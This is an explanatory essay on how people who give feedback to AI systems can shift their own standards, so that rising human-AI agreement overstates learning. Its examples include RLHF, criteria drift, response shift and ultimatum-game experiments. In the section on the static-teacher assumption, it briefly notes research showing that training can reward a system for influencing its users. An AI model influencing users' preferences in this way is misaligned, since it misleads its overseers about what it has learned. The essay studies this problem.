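# How teaching an AI can change the teacher's own concepts and preferences

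## Why agreement between a person and an AI can rise for two reasons

Interactive alignment means making an AI system follow human aims through repeated exchange with people, rather than training it once on a fixed dataset. A person (the teacher) provides ratings, labels, corrections or demonstrations. Developers use that input to adjust the system (the learner). The teacher then judges its new output, and the cycle repeats.

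Agreement between a person and an AI can rise because the AI has learned what the person wants, because the person's own standards have moved toward the AI's, or both. A teacher who spends weeks looking at a system's output may change where they draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable. If the new line is closer to the system's, agreement rises even if the system has changed little. Developers usually take rising agreement as a sign that the system has learned, which may be partly or entirely wrong. Anyone evaluating the training therefore needs to know how much of the increase came from changes in the system and how much from changes in the teacher.

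### How a system learns from a person's judgements

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard procedure, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote answers to prompts, and the developers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the developers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, they trained the language model to produce answers that score well on the reward model, with a penalty for differing too much from the version trained by imitation.

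The middle step needs an assumption about how a person's aims produce the choices they report. This assumption is the preference model. The usual one, named after Bradley and Terry, gives every answer a score r and sets the chance that a person picks answer y over answer y′ to prompt x at

P(y over y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives the better answer about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. From then on the score stands in for the person. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, write the last step as maximising the average fitted score over prompts and answers, and no human appears anywhere in that formula.

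The steps can repeat, with new comparisons of outputs from the newest version of the system. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a typical contract in which comparisons arrive in weekly batches over six weeks, ideally on outputs from the current family of models. A teacher in week five may therefore be judging answers that the judgements from week one have already shaped. Training now also uses AI-generated feedback, and according to Lambert the balance between human and AI feedback for the latest models is unknown.

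### The assumption that the teacher stands still

The recipe treats the teacher's standard as fixed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the assumption that, for a given prompt, one answer has some stable probability of beating another, each label is a noisy sample of that probability, and enough labels average the noise away. Chen and colleagues object that this leaves out the history of the interaction and reduces the person to a source of labels. Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, also criticise RLHF for treating human cognition as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that when preferences change, training that ignores the change can reward a system for influencing its users.

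In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) think the assumption is a reasonable approximation when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, hold views that persist over time, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many tasks plausibly meet these conditions, especially those in which one answer is clearly better. But a person's concept of "toxic", "harmful" or "helpful", meaning the rule they use to decide what the label covers, may be only half-formed when they start work. In two datasets of human feedback, Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Being inconsistent with oneself is different from drifting toward an AI's judgments, but the size of the effect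 suggests how unsettled a person's standard can be.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that when a rater's standard fluctuates independently around a stable value, the fluctuations behave like ordinary label noise, so more data dilutes them, but a persistent shift in one direction does not average out, however many labels the developers buy. If working conditions push many raters the same way, comparing the raters with one another will not reveal the shift either. Their concern is stress among annotators, and they hypothesize about its effect rather than measure it, but the statistical point holds for any cause. Whether repeated labelling changes the labeller's preferences is one of the open questions Lambert lists for the field.

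### A worked example: the toxicity boundary

Suppose every comment on a website has a fixed hostility score from 0 to 100. At first, the teacher calls a comment toxic if it scores 40 or more, while the AI uses a threshold of 70. After some weeks of training, both use 60, so the 30-point gap has closed. But the AI moved only 10 points and the teacher moved 20, so two-thirds of the new agreement came from the teacher.

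A held-out panel, a group of people who never interact with the learner, judges the same comments. The panel's boundary was 40 at the start and is still 40. Measured against that boundary, the learner's error fell only from 30 points to 20.

A developer would normally see percentages of agreement rather than boundaries. Teacher and learner at first disagree about every comment between 40 and 70, so if the comments are spread evenly over the scale, they agree on 70% of them. The learner also agrees with the panel on 70%. Three quite different sequences of events can follow.

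| What happens during training | Learner's agreement with the teacher afterwards | Learner's agreement with the panel afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The learner moves to 40 and the teacher stays | 100% | 100% |
| Both move to 60 | 100% | 80% |
| The teacher moves to 70 and the learner stays | 100% | 70% |

The middle column shows ordinary accuracy, the share of items on which the learner's label matches the teacher's, so it depends only on the distance between the two boundaries at the time of testing. In the last row, accuracy is 100% even though the learner has learned nothing.

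The usual precaution is to test on comments that the learner never saw in training. This guards against memorising, but it does not detect a shift in the teacher's standard, because the same teacher labelled the test comments with the same shifted standard. Adding more teachers does not help if they have all been working with the same learner. The test needs labels from people who have not worked with the learner.

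Labels from before training would help tell the two reasons apart. A learner at 60 matches the teacher's original labels on only 80% of comments, so checking against those labels would reveal the discrepancy. In practice, such labels are easily lost or outdated. A chatbot gives new answers in every round, so old comparisons soon cover answers that it no longer gives. Lambert also reports that teams expect to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems, and those batches record the teacher's starting judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the datasets open to outside analysis often include timestamps, include rater identities less reliably, and usually lack any record of what a rater had seen before.

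InstructGPT's developers partly dealt with this problem. The contractors who produced the training data also did the main evaluations, and they preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. If the contractors had drifted toward the system's way of answering, that figure would include the drift. But Ouyang and colleagues also hired separate labelers who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Drift among the contractors is therefore unlikely to explain most of the preference for InstructGPT.

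A second check was weaker for this purpose. The developers divided their training labelers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four groups at a time, and tested each model on the group left out. Accuracy was 69.6% on the labelers left out, against 72.4% on those whose data the models were trained on. All the labelers had worked on the project, and the check did not compare anyone with their earlier self, so a shift common to all five groups would not change either figure.

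In the toxicity example, the panel's 40 records only the views of people who have not met the learner, so it does not establish whether the teacher's move to 60 was an improvement. The 20-point difference could be an induced shift, which the machine's behaviour brought about, or a natural shift, which would have happened anyway. It could also include criteria drift, a change in standards caused by the grading itself. Anchor items, which are unchanged comments that the teacher judges again at intervals, can show that the teacher moved, but not why.

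When teachers compare answers in pairs, the same reasoning applies to how they weigh, for example, brevity against detail, since there is no single boundary to watch.

### Two meanings of "interactive alignment"

"Interactive alignment" has an older meaning in the study of dialogue, and by that meaning the teacher and learner who meet at 60 have succeeded completely. Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, use the phrase for the process by which two speakers come to share the same representations, from word choice up to their picture of the situation. They think this process is largely automatic. One of their main examples is a cooperative game in which two players in separate rooms look at the same maze and have to tell each other where they are. Some pairs came to describe positions as shapes, such as an "upside down T shape", while others counted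 along paths from a corner. The schemes were often idiosyncratic, but both members of a pair ended up with the same one.

In the maze game, any scheme for describing a maze works if both players use it, so it doesn't matter which player adapted to the other. In training an AI, this matters a great deal because the aim is for the system to follow the person.

Here "interactive alignment" refers only to the AI sense. Researchers in human-computer interaction use the term somewhat more narrowly. In *Interactive AI Alignment*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) apply it to an end user settling, while using a system, what the system should do, how it should do it, and whether the result is good. They allow that alignment can run both ways, since users also have to learn what the system can do. In *SPEAR*, Long and Chilton (2026) give the human side a larger role but do not count human adaptation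 as alignment in itself. For example, a user may adapt to a system by coming to expect lasting memory that it cannot reliably provide, and that expectation is mistaken.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) connect the two traditions in *Concept Alignment*, arguing that people and AI systems need shared concepts before they can share values, and that back-and-forth interaction is one way to develop those concepts. They also observe that RLHF works on behaviour, and that it is unclear whether it leads a system to form human-like concepts. Agreement at 60 is therefore agreement about labels, and the teacher and the learner may still be applying different rules that give the same answers on the comments tested.

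### Co-adaptation and four kinds of evidence

Co-adaptation is the general name for a process in which a human and a machine both change in response to each other. Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, found researchers using "co-adaptation" and "co-learning" interchangeably, and using "co" to mean sometimes "collaborative" and sometimes "mutual".

Mutual adaptation isn't necessarily good or bad. Li and Song treat it as a design goal, and report 85.5% success in a collaborative navigation task against 70.3% for the baseline. Success in navigation can be measured without relying on anyone's opinion, but toxicity can only be measured through people's judgements, so a shift in the teacher's judgements can go unnoticed. The same can happen in everyday use. Long and Chilton imagine a traveller who once says that a more distant airport is fine if it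 saves $100. A booking agent saves this as a default, and the traveller keeps accepting it even on trips where a short journey to the airport has come to matter more, so the log would show growing agreement.

There is little direct evidence of how much of a rise in agreement comes from the person changing. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works and found mutual adaptation in only seven. Another 23 used single-shot designs with no adaptation on either side, and only 11 of the 50 observed people for more than one episode. Researchers cannot detect a change in a person's standards if they observe that person only once. The best available evidence therefore comes from four neighbouring fields, though none of them measures exactly the person's share of the rise.

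Brain-computer interfaces use brain activity to move a cursor or an artificial limb, and researchers can watch both the person's neural code and the machine's decoder change. But a change in the neural code for moving a cursor isn't evidence that the person's opinions have changed.

Experiments with robots and adaptation games record actions, so they can show which partner gave way when the two began with different plans. A person who gave way may still think their original plan was better.

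Recommender systems log choices, often from many people over long periods, and researchers can use these logs to check whether choices shift along with what the system offers. But people can only choose from what they see, so a change in what they click does not necessarily mean that their preferences have changed.

The research closest to what a teacher does is on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. These studies compare the judgements people make with and without the advice. The comparison can show that advice changed a verdict, but showing that the person's standard changed requires a later test without the advice.

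## Deciding which kind of change to look for

In the toxicity example, the teacher's boundary moved from 40 to 60. A training log would show only that the teacher now accepts comments they used to call toxic. At least five different changes in a person can produce this pattern, and they require different responses. A developer can rescale the scores of a teacher who has only become more lenient, but rescaling can't make the old and new labels comparable if the teacher's concept of toxicity has changed, because the teacher is then answering a different question.

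### Five changes that look alike in the data

Some teachers choose labels to steer the system rather than to report their own judgement. A teacher who thinks the system flags too much may label a comment at 50 acceptable so that it will flag less, while still thinking the comment toxic. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), earlier research found that annotators often adjust their answers when they believe a system will learn from them. To check for this, a developer can ask the teacher to judge similar comments and make clear that these answers won't be used for training. If the boundary goes back to 40, the teacher's concept of toxicity has not changed.

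Other teachers keep their view of the comments but use the scale differently. After a month of ugly comments, a teacher might give a hostility rating of 3 to comments that used to get a 4. The scores fall, but the order of the comments stays the same. In *Who Drifted* (2026), the researchers deliberately made an AI judge harsher without changing the model or its 0-to-4 scale, partly by instructing it to pick the lower of two adjacent scores when in doubt. Pairwise comparisons largely avoid the problem. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so taking a point off every answer changes none of the predicted choices. Yes-or-no labels are still open to the problem, because a lenient teacher and a teacher with a new concept may both stop calling the comment at 50 toxic.

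The pattern of changed labels reveals a revised concept. Suppose a teacher at first labels every comment containing a slur as toxic, but later decides that quoting a slur to condemn it doesn't count. The labels then change for one type of comment, and the teacher ranks those comments as less toxic than others that once seemed milder. The teacher can often state the new rule and would want to apply it to the old comments too. A teacher who had only become more lenient would let through borderline comments of every type.

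A teacher can also keep the concept but change their preference. They still call a comment toxic but no longer want the website to remove it, perhaps because they now value open argument more. To detect this, a developer has to ask separately whether the comment is toxic and whether the site should remove it. Only the answer about removal will change. If the teacher makes the same choice for a site they use themselves, when no system is learning from the answer, they are probably not just trying to influence the system.

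Finally, a teacher can lose the skill of applying a standard that hasn't changed. After months of accepting suggested labels, a teacher who used to recognise coded insults may start to miss them. When a colleague explains the code in a comment, this teacher agrees at once that the comment is toxic. A teacher whose concept of toxicity had changed would still call it acceptable after the explanation.

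### Alpha, beta and gamma change

Organisational psychologists faced a similar problem when they surveyed employees before and after a training programme. In 1976, Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager proposed three types of change. *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change* (Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein, 1984) reproduces their definitions. In alpha change, the level of the thing being measured changes while the scale and the concept stay constant. In beta change, the respondent has recalibrated part of the scale. In gamma change, the respondent has redefined what the scale measures.

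Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980), in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, give the example of managers who rate their subordinates on "peer leadership". If a manager rates the same behaviour 2 the first time and 3 the second, and "peer leadership" still means the same thing to the manager, that is beta change. They would read a new rating as alpha change, which they also call real change, only after ruling out gamma and beta change.

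Their method asks people to rate both how things are and how they would like them to be. For each person, they fit a line that predicts the second set of ideal ratings, Y, from the first set, X:

Y = a + bX.

If a is 0 and b is 1, the scale has not changed. If b is 1 but a is not 0, every rating has shifted by the same amount. Any other value of b means the person has stretched or compressed the scale. A weak correlation between the two sets may mean the person now understands the questions differently, which would be gamma change.

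The same arithmetic works for anchor items. A teacher whose old ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 5 become 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives a = −1 and b = 1, which looks like plain leniency. If the new ratings bear little relation to the old ones, a changed concept is the more likely cause, though carelessness or lost skill would also scatter them. Because the anchor items haven't changed, a new rating can't reflect alpha change in them.

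These categories are clearer than the statistical methods for telling them apart. Schmitt and his co-authors compared three methods on 110 students who rated their instructor early in a course and again either just before the first exam (61 students) or just after it (49 students). Two of the methods gave similar results, but the third, which also used ratings of an ideal, gave rather different ones. A developer should therefore be wary of concluding from one statistical test that a change is "beta" or "gamma".

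### Response shift

Health researchers study much the same thing under the name "response shift". *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues. Participants in a programme to reduce dogmatism rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet in interviews they said the programme was beneficial. Howard and colleagues suspected that the participants' internal standard for dogmatism had changed.

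Sprangers and Schwartz later divided response shift into recalibration, reprioritization and reconceptualization. A patient who rates back pain at 5 out of 10 may rate the same pain at 3 after a kidney stone, having learned what severe pain is like (recalibration). After a disabling car crash, relationships may come to matter more to someone's quality of life than physical ability does (reprioritization). After depression, a person may start to count exhaustion as part of mental health (reconceptualization). Vanier and colleagues prefer a broader definition, under which response shift has occurred whenever a change in the thing measured doesn't fully explain the change in the answers.

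The amounts can be large enough to matter. In an illustrative case in *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology*, a patient rates his pain at 8 before treatment and 5 afterwards, then looks back and decides the earlier pain was really a 6. His revised rating reduces the improvement from three points to one. Such revised ratings aren't proof either, because, as Vanier and colleagues note, people may infer how they used to feel from how much they expected to change.

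*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies, 130 of which had detected some response shift. But only 16.3% of the studies' 4,868 tests for separate effects found one. Most median recalibration effects were between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, and the medians for the other two types rarely exceeded 0.15. So response shifts are common but usually modest. Illness is a much bigger event than a few weeks of labelling, though, so we can't tell from these figures how much a teacher is likely to change.

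The two vocabularies match the five changes only in part.

| Change in the teacher | Organisational psychology | Health research |
|---|---|---|
| Answering for effect | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Using the scale more strictly or leniently | Beta change | Recalibration |
| Revising a concept | Gamma change | Reconceptualization |
| Coming to want something else | Alpha change, if the rating measures liking | Closest to reprioritization |
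| Losing a skill | Alpha change, if the test measures the skill | No equivalent |

These categories fit preferences least well. Bedeian and colleagues define any change in a person's ideal as gamma change, so they would include a teacher who has come to want shorter answers. In health research, reprioritization makes it harder to compare a patient's scores over time, but when someone is training an AI, the weight a teacher gives to brevity or detail is what the system should learn.

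### Evidence that labelling changes concepts

Of the five changes, concept revision has the most direct evidence from labelling. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) introduced the term "concept evolution" for the way a person's idea of a category changes while they label examples of it. *Machine Teaching* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with someone labelling web pages about gardening. The person first includes botanical gardens' pages and later decides that they don't belong, which leaves the earlier labels wrong by the person's own standard.

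Across five experiments, one of them a controlled lab study, Kulesza and colleagues found that people labelled more consistently with a tool for organising their decisions than with ordinary labelling. Amershi (2016) suggests the tool helped by making earlier decisions visible and easier to recall. A person sorting web pages can revise a concept just by meeting awkward cases, even without feedback from a machine, so some of the change in any teacher's concepts would probably have happened whatever the learner did.

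A decade later, *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reported the process in people judging a language model's output, and named it criteria drift. Nine practitioners worked with a model that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. They used a tool called EvalGen, in which GPT-4 suggested criteria, the participant graded a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool picked the automatic checks that best matched those grades. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were.

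Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of failure, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria to fit what the model was doing. Two of them began with the rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke it, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of the two also admitted to twice marking outputs as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

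The relaxed proper-noun rule should worry a developer most, because the standard moved toward what the system could already do. The change could reflect a new concept or leniency, and one way to tell would be to ask whether the participants would accept the same errors from a different system. Shankar and colleagues had no comparison group, and a study of nine people in one session can't show how common such changes are. They doubt that more time would settle the matter. If criteria depend on the outputs a person has seen, a new version of the model can change them again. They also point out that instructors revise their marking schemes as they read students' work, so the effect is not unique to AI.

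In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) recorded people's evaluation criteria before AI outputs could influence them. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used such services. For each of three scenarios, such as giving weight-loss advice or a hint on an algebra problem, participants first wrote criteria after reading only the prompt. They then read three AI-generated answers and added or revised criteria.

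Many of the later criteria corrected faults in the AI's answers. After seeing an answer that recommended a paleo diet, one dietitian added that answers should not recommend it. But participants also wrote criteria around features that the answers already had, such as bulleted lists and an encouraging tone. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether the text was easy to understand before seeing any answers, and an average of 4.2 each afterwards. Criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. The later count covers only new or revised criteria, so that fall doesn't mean the dietitians had dropped the idea, but it suggests that the answers drew their attention to some qualities more than to others.

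Szymanski and colleagues also had five language models write criteria. Seeing the same three answers made the criteria of the models, experts and lay users more alike, without any training. Because all the participants saw the same set, the experiment can't show whether different answers would have led them to different criteria.

The features that catch people's attention aren't always good ones. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged language-model answers over three rounds and tended to reward dense text and many references, whether or not the references were credible.

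### Tools that help people settle a concept

Several newer tools are designed on the assumption that people find their criteria by looking at outputs. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), for example, describes a scoring tool that builds its rules from comparisons between examples. Such tools may well improve the teacher's thinking, but they make the usual measures of success harder to interpret.

In *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), 15 practitioners refined criteria for an AI judge over six tasks each, for a total of 131 evaluations. Participants rewrote the criteria, changed their own verdicts or switched to a different AI judge. Any of these changes can turn a disagreement into an agreement, and we can't tell from the final rate of agreement which of them did.

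The same difficulty affects Mocha, a tool described in *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues, 2025). Eighteen participants labelled either business reviews or passages from tales. Mocha then showed them slightly altered versions of those texts that were likely to deserve a different label. Some participants changed their definitions as a result. One decided that "service" should also cover remarks about the staff. Others kept their first label and used it to decide the new cases.

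For 16 of the 18 participants, training on the altered examples improved the model's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of relevant items it finds. For the tales, agreement between participants and their own models was 0.87, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while agreement among participants was only 0.41. So each model fitted its own teacher. But Gebreegziabher and colleagues scored the models against each participant's final labels, so a participant who had redefined "service" along the way was treated as having meant the new definition from the start.

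Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) encountered changes in the teacher's concept while designing the experiment for *Agile Deliberation*. Nine people each spent two 90-minute sessions defining a concept for an image classifier, either "healthy food" or "paid to play" (pictures that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment). In one session they searched for difficult cases themselves. In the other, the system found borderline images, such as salads in creamy dressing, and rewrote the definition to fit the person's labels and comments. With the system's help, average F1 scores were 0.59 for "paid to play" and 0.58 for "healthy food", compared with 0.48 for both when a model used only the initial description.

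Having each person define the same concept with both methods would have been a better comparison, but Wang and colleagues ruled it out because they expected the first session to fix the person's boundary for the concept and bias the second. They didn't measure that effect. Participants labelled the test images after they had finished defining the concept, so a model working from the initial description may have scored badly partly because the participant's concept had since changed.

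### If preferences are constructed when someone asks

One objection to the argument so far is that the teacher often had no initial standard for training to shift. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on the view, associated with the psychologist Paul Slovic, that people often form a preference only when asked for it, using whatever considerations seem relevant. In experiments that Lichtenstein and Slovic published in 1971, people chose option A over option B but rated B higher when they had to put a number on each. Tversky and Kahneman found that people choose differently when they hear of a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

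In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked people whether they would buy various goods at a price made from the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. People with higher digits offered more, but the relative order of their offers still made sense. For example, they offered more for better wine than for ordinary wine. An arbitrary number had set the level of their offers, and they were consistent from there on. A teacher's consistency is therefore weak evidence that the standard existed before the teaching began.

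If this is right, it makes little sense to say that the learner distorted the teacher's preference about, for example, how apologetic a customer-service reply should be, because the teacher may never have had one. The teacher's answers could still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference, and that training on it can be defensible.

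The objection doesn't cover every case, because some teachers work to a standard that someone else has already set. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and that they screened prospective labelers partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. Labelers in that position can drift from the instructions even if they started with no opinion of their own. The dietitians' rules about sugar and fibre also rested on professional knowledge they had before seeing any answers.

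Teachers who had no earlier preference can't lose one, but the replies they happen to see, and the order in which they see them, can still help decide what they come to want. Suppose two teachers have no view about apologies, and one spends the first week on curt replies while the other spends it on effusive ones. They might settle on different standards, and each might apply their own consistently and end up in close agreement with the system they trained.

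A developer can test for this by randomly assigning teachers to see different sets or orders of outputs, then asking all of them about the same new examples. If the groups' standards differ, what they were shown has shaped the preferences the system is learning. In interactive training, many of those outputs come from the learner. Even the preference of the teacher who prefers A in 75% of contexts depends on the mix of contexts, which the learner partly supplies.

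## Deciding what to tell and teach the people who give feedback

Telling people that an AI will learn from their choices may be enough to change those choices, even before the AI has shown them anything. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis have tested this repeatedly. Some of the change they found was still there days later, after they had told people that the training was over.

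Their experiments use the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split $10, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept even $1, but people often turn down offers below about 30% of the total. Researchers therefore use the game to measure how much people will give up for fairness.

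### Choosing differently when an AI is learning

In the first of two experiments in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people played 24 rounds as the responder. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and half came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 participants that an AI would learn from their choices and that they would meet it in a later session. On every round, these participants saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the offer was training an AI. The other 103 played the same game and heard nothing about training.

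The people who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less). Based on the reported test statistic, the groups differed by roughly a third of a standard deviation. The researchers found no difference for offers of $4 or more.

Self-interest could explain this result, because the participants expected to face the AI later, when the bonus would be larger, and so had a reason to teach it generosity. The second experiment therefore added a group of 107 people who were told that only other participants would meet the AI. They rejected unfair offers about as often as the 127 people who expected to meet it themselves, and both groups rejected more than the 101 controls, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. Both training groups also seemed readier to refuse $4, so the lowest offer they considered acceptable may have risen.

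*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) then reported five studies, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The shift appeared whether or not participants could benefit from it. According to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, the researchers still found the effect after removing the webcam picture. This addressed a concern that people played fair because the picture made them feel watched.

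The results were much the same when participants were told that nobody in the study would meet the trained AI, according to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work. This makes it less likely that participants trained the AI well for others in the hope that others would do the same for them.

Punishment is another possible motive. People may reject an unfair offer because they are angry with the proposer, even, it seems, when the proposer is a machine. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments in which more than 6,000 participants gave up their own money to punish unfair machines as often as unfair humans. Treiman and her co-authors likewise found no difference in how people treated offers from the AI and from other players. But their control group faced the same unfair offers and had the same reasons for anger, so anger alone can't explain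 the gap between the groups. Anger could contribute if people find punishment more worthwhile when the AI might learn from it, though that motive is already close to teaching.

Participants in the 2023 experiments gave up little money when they refused unfair offers to teach the AI. Their bonus was 5% of the amount won in one randomly chosen round, so refusing a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents. People accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, so the effect might shrink if teaching cost more. But people who label data for a living usually lose no money by choosing a different label.

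### A shift toward what people want to teach

In these experiments, both groups received the same balanced range of offers, but the participants who were training the AI became less willing to accept what it proposed. This isn't an induced shift, because the change came from the researchers' announcement and nothing in the AI's behaviour pulled people toward a machine's standard.

An AI's agreement with its teacher can still be misleading. Suppose a person ordinarily accepts offers of $3 or more but accepts only $4 or more when teaching an AI. The AI learns the $4 minimum and matches the teacher's training answers on every offer, even though the teacher doesn't use that minimum anywhere else. If whole-dollar offers from $1 to $6 are equally common, the AI matches people who use the ordinary $3 minimum on only five offers out of six.

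The standard an AI should learn depends on its job. Treiman gives the example of people who drive extra carefully because a self-driving car is learning from them. In a city where most drivers go through a short yellow light, a car that always stops might be more dangerous. But someone who would scroll past a nasty comment as a reader may flag it when labelling comments for a content moderation system, and the website's owner might reasonably want the system to flag it too.

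Professional annotators know they are training an AI, like the training group, while ordinary users whose clicks a company records are closer to the control group. A developer who finds that annotators are stricter than users shouldn't assume that the annotators have drifted, because they may have been stricter from the start. A held-out panel has the same problem. If the teachers think they are shaping an AI and the panel's members think they are answering an opinion survey, a difference between them could come from what the developer told each group.

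People don't always teach an AI to be fair. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within 16 hours because users deliberately taught it to produce racist and sexist messages. Even well-meaning teachers may disagree about what to teach. An equal split is an obvious standard of fairness in the ultimatum game, but there is no standard that simple for deciding who should get a donated kidney.

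The wording of the announcement probably matters too. Treiman and her co-authors told participants that an AI would learn from their choices but didn't explain how. Some participants may have thought it would copy them, and others that it would look for the lowest offer they would take. The researchers expect people to become more punitive if told that the AI is trying to maximise its own earnings. They haven't reported testing this, but it is a good reason for a developer to give every teacher the same explanation and keep a record of it.

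### Why the change lasted

Treiman and colleagues invited participants back to play and told them their choices would no longer train an AI. According to GovTech, people returned two or three days later, after a first session of only about five minutes. Those who had trained the AI kept playing in their new way, and the researchers concluded that it had become a habit.

This is a problem for developers who try to detect steering by asking for judgements outside training. Here the boundary didn't return to where it was, so that check would have suggested that these people had changed their minds about fairness. They may have, but they may also have repeated a familiar response, wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices, or not quite believed that the training was over.

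A researcher would need a different task to separate these explanations. A habit of pressing "reject" in the ultimatum game shouldn't affect how someone divides money when they propose the split, but a new view of fairness probably should. The return session used the same game, so it can't show which explanation is right. It does show that a teacher can start giving certain answers to influence the AI and keep giving them when they no longer have any influence. The check is more likely to work if the developer runs it early, and it works better still if the teacher has judged some of the same items before hearing about the training.

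A later paper, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), casts doubt on how much calculation was involved even at the start. Participants trained an AI to respond to offers rather than make them, and some were told that they would later make offers to this AI. Accepting every offer would have earned them more money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. Across three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers anyway, which the researchers took as a sign that they were relying on intuition.

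That fits a doubt Kool had already raised about the 2024 results. According to WashU's account, the researchers had not asked participants about their motives, and Kool suggested that people may have followed a natural tendency to reject offers that seemed unfair, without thinking much about the consequences. If so, "steering" overstates how deliberate much of their behavior was, and a developer couldn't detect the effect by asking teachers whether they answered strategically, since many would truthfully say no.

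People who teach an AI could still shift toward its preferences in other settings. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, researchers measured how participants responded to unequal offers, had them learn another person's preferences, then measured their own responses again, with a different proposer on every round. The participants picked up the other person's dislike of unequal splits, including those in their own favour. Repeating the three phases with an AI in the other person's place would test whether teachers absorb a learner's standard. Treiman and her co-authors didn't test this, because they compared people who had heard about training with people who hadn't.

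### Teaching people to judge as the learner assumes

When a preference model describes people's choices badly, developers usually look for a better model. They can also try to change how people choose so that the model fits, as Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

They studied tasks in which a person compares two sequences of actions, called segments, that start in the same place and have the same length. The most common assumption is that people prefer the segment that collects more reward along the way. The total reward in a segment is its partial return. If the rewards in segment A add up to R(A), and those in segment B to R(B), then

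P(A over B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)),

where σ is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Another assumption is that people judge how good the decisions were. Let V\*(s) be the most reward anyone could still collect from situation s, and let Q\*(s, a) be the most they could still collect after taking action a there. The difference between the two is what the action has cost. The regret of a segment is the sum of these costs over all its steps:

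regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)].

Less regret is better, so the order of the two segments is reversed in the formula:

P(A over B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A)).

The two models can give opposite results. In the paper's example, a delivery vehicle moves around a grid. It loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the trip. Suppose the goal is six moves east and the only two coins are within three moves west. Each coin can be collected only once. Segment A goes three moves west and picks up both coins, while segment B goes three moves east and picks up none.

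| | Segment A (west, two coins) | Segment B (east, no coins) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Best total for the whole trip from the start | 44 | 44 |
| Best total for a trip that begins with this segment | −1 + 41 = 40 | −3 + 47 = 44 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |
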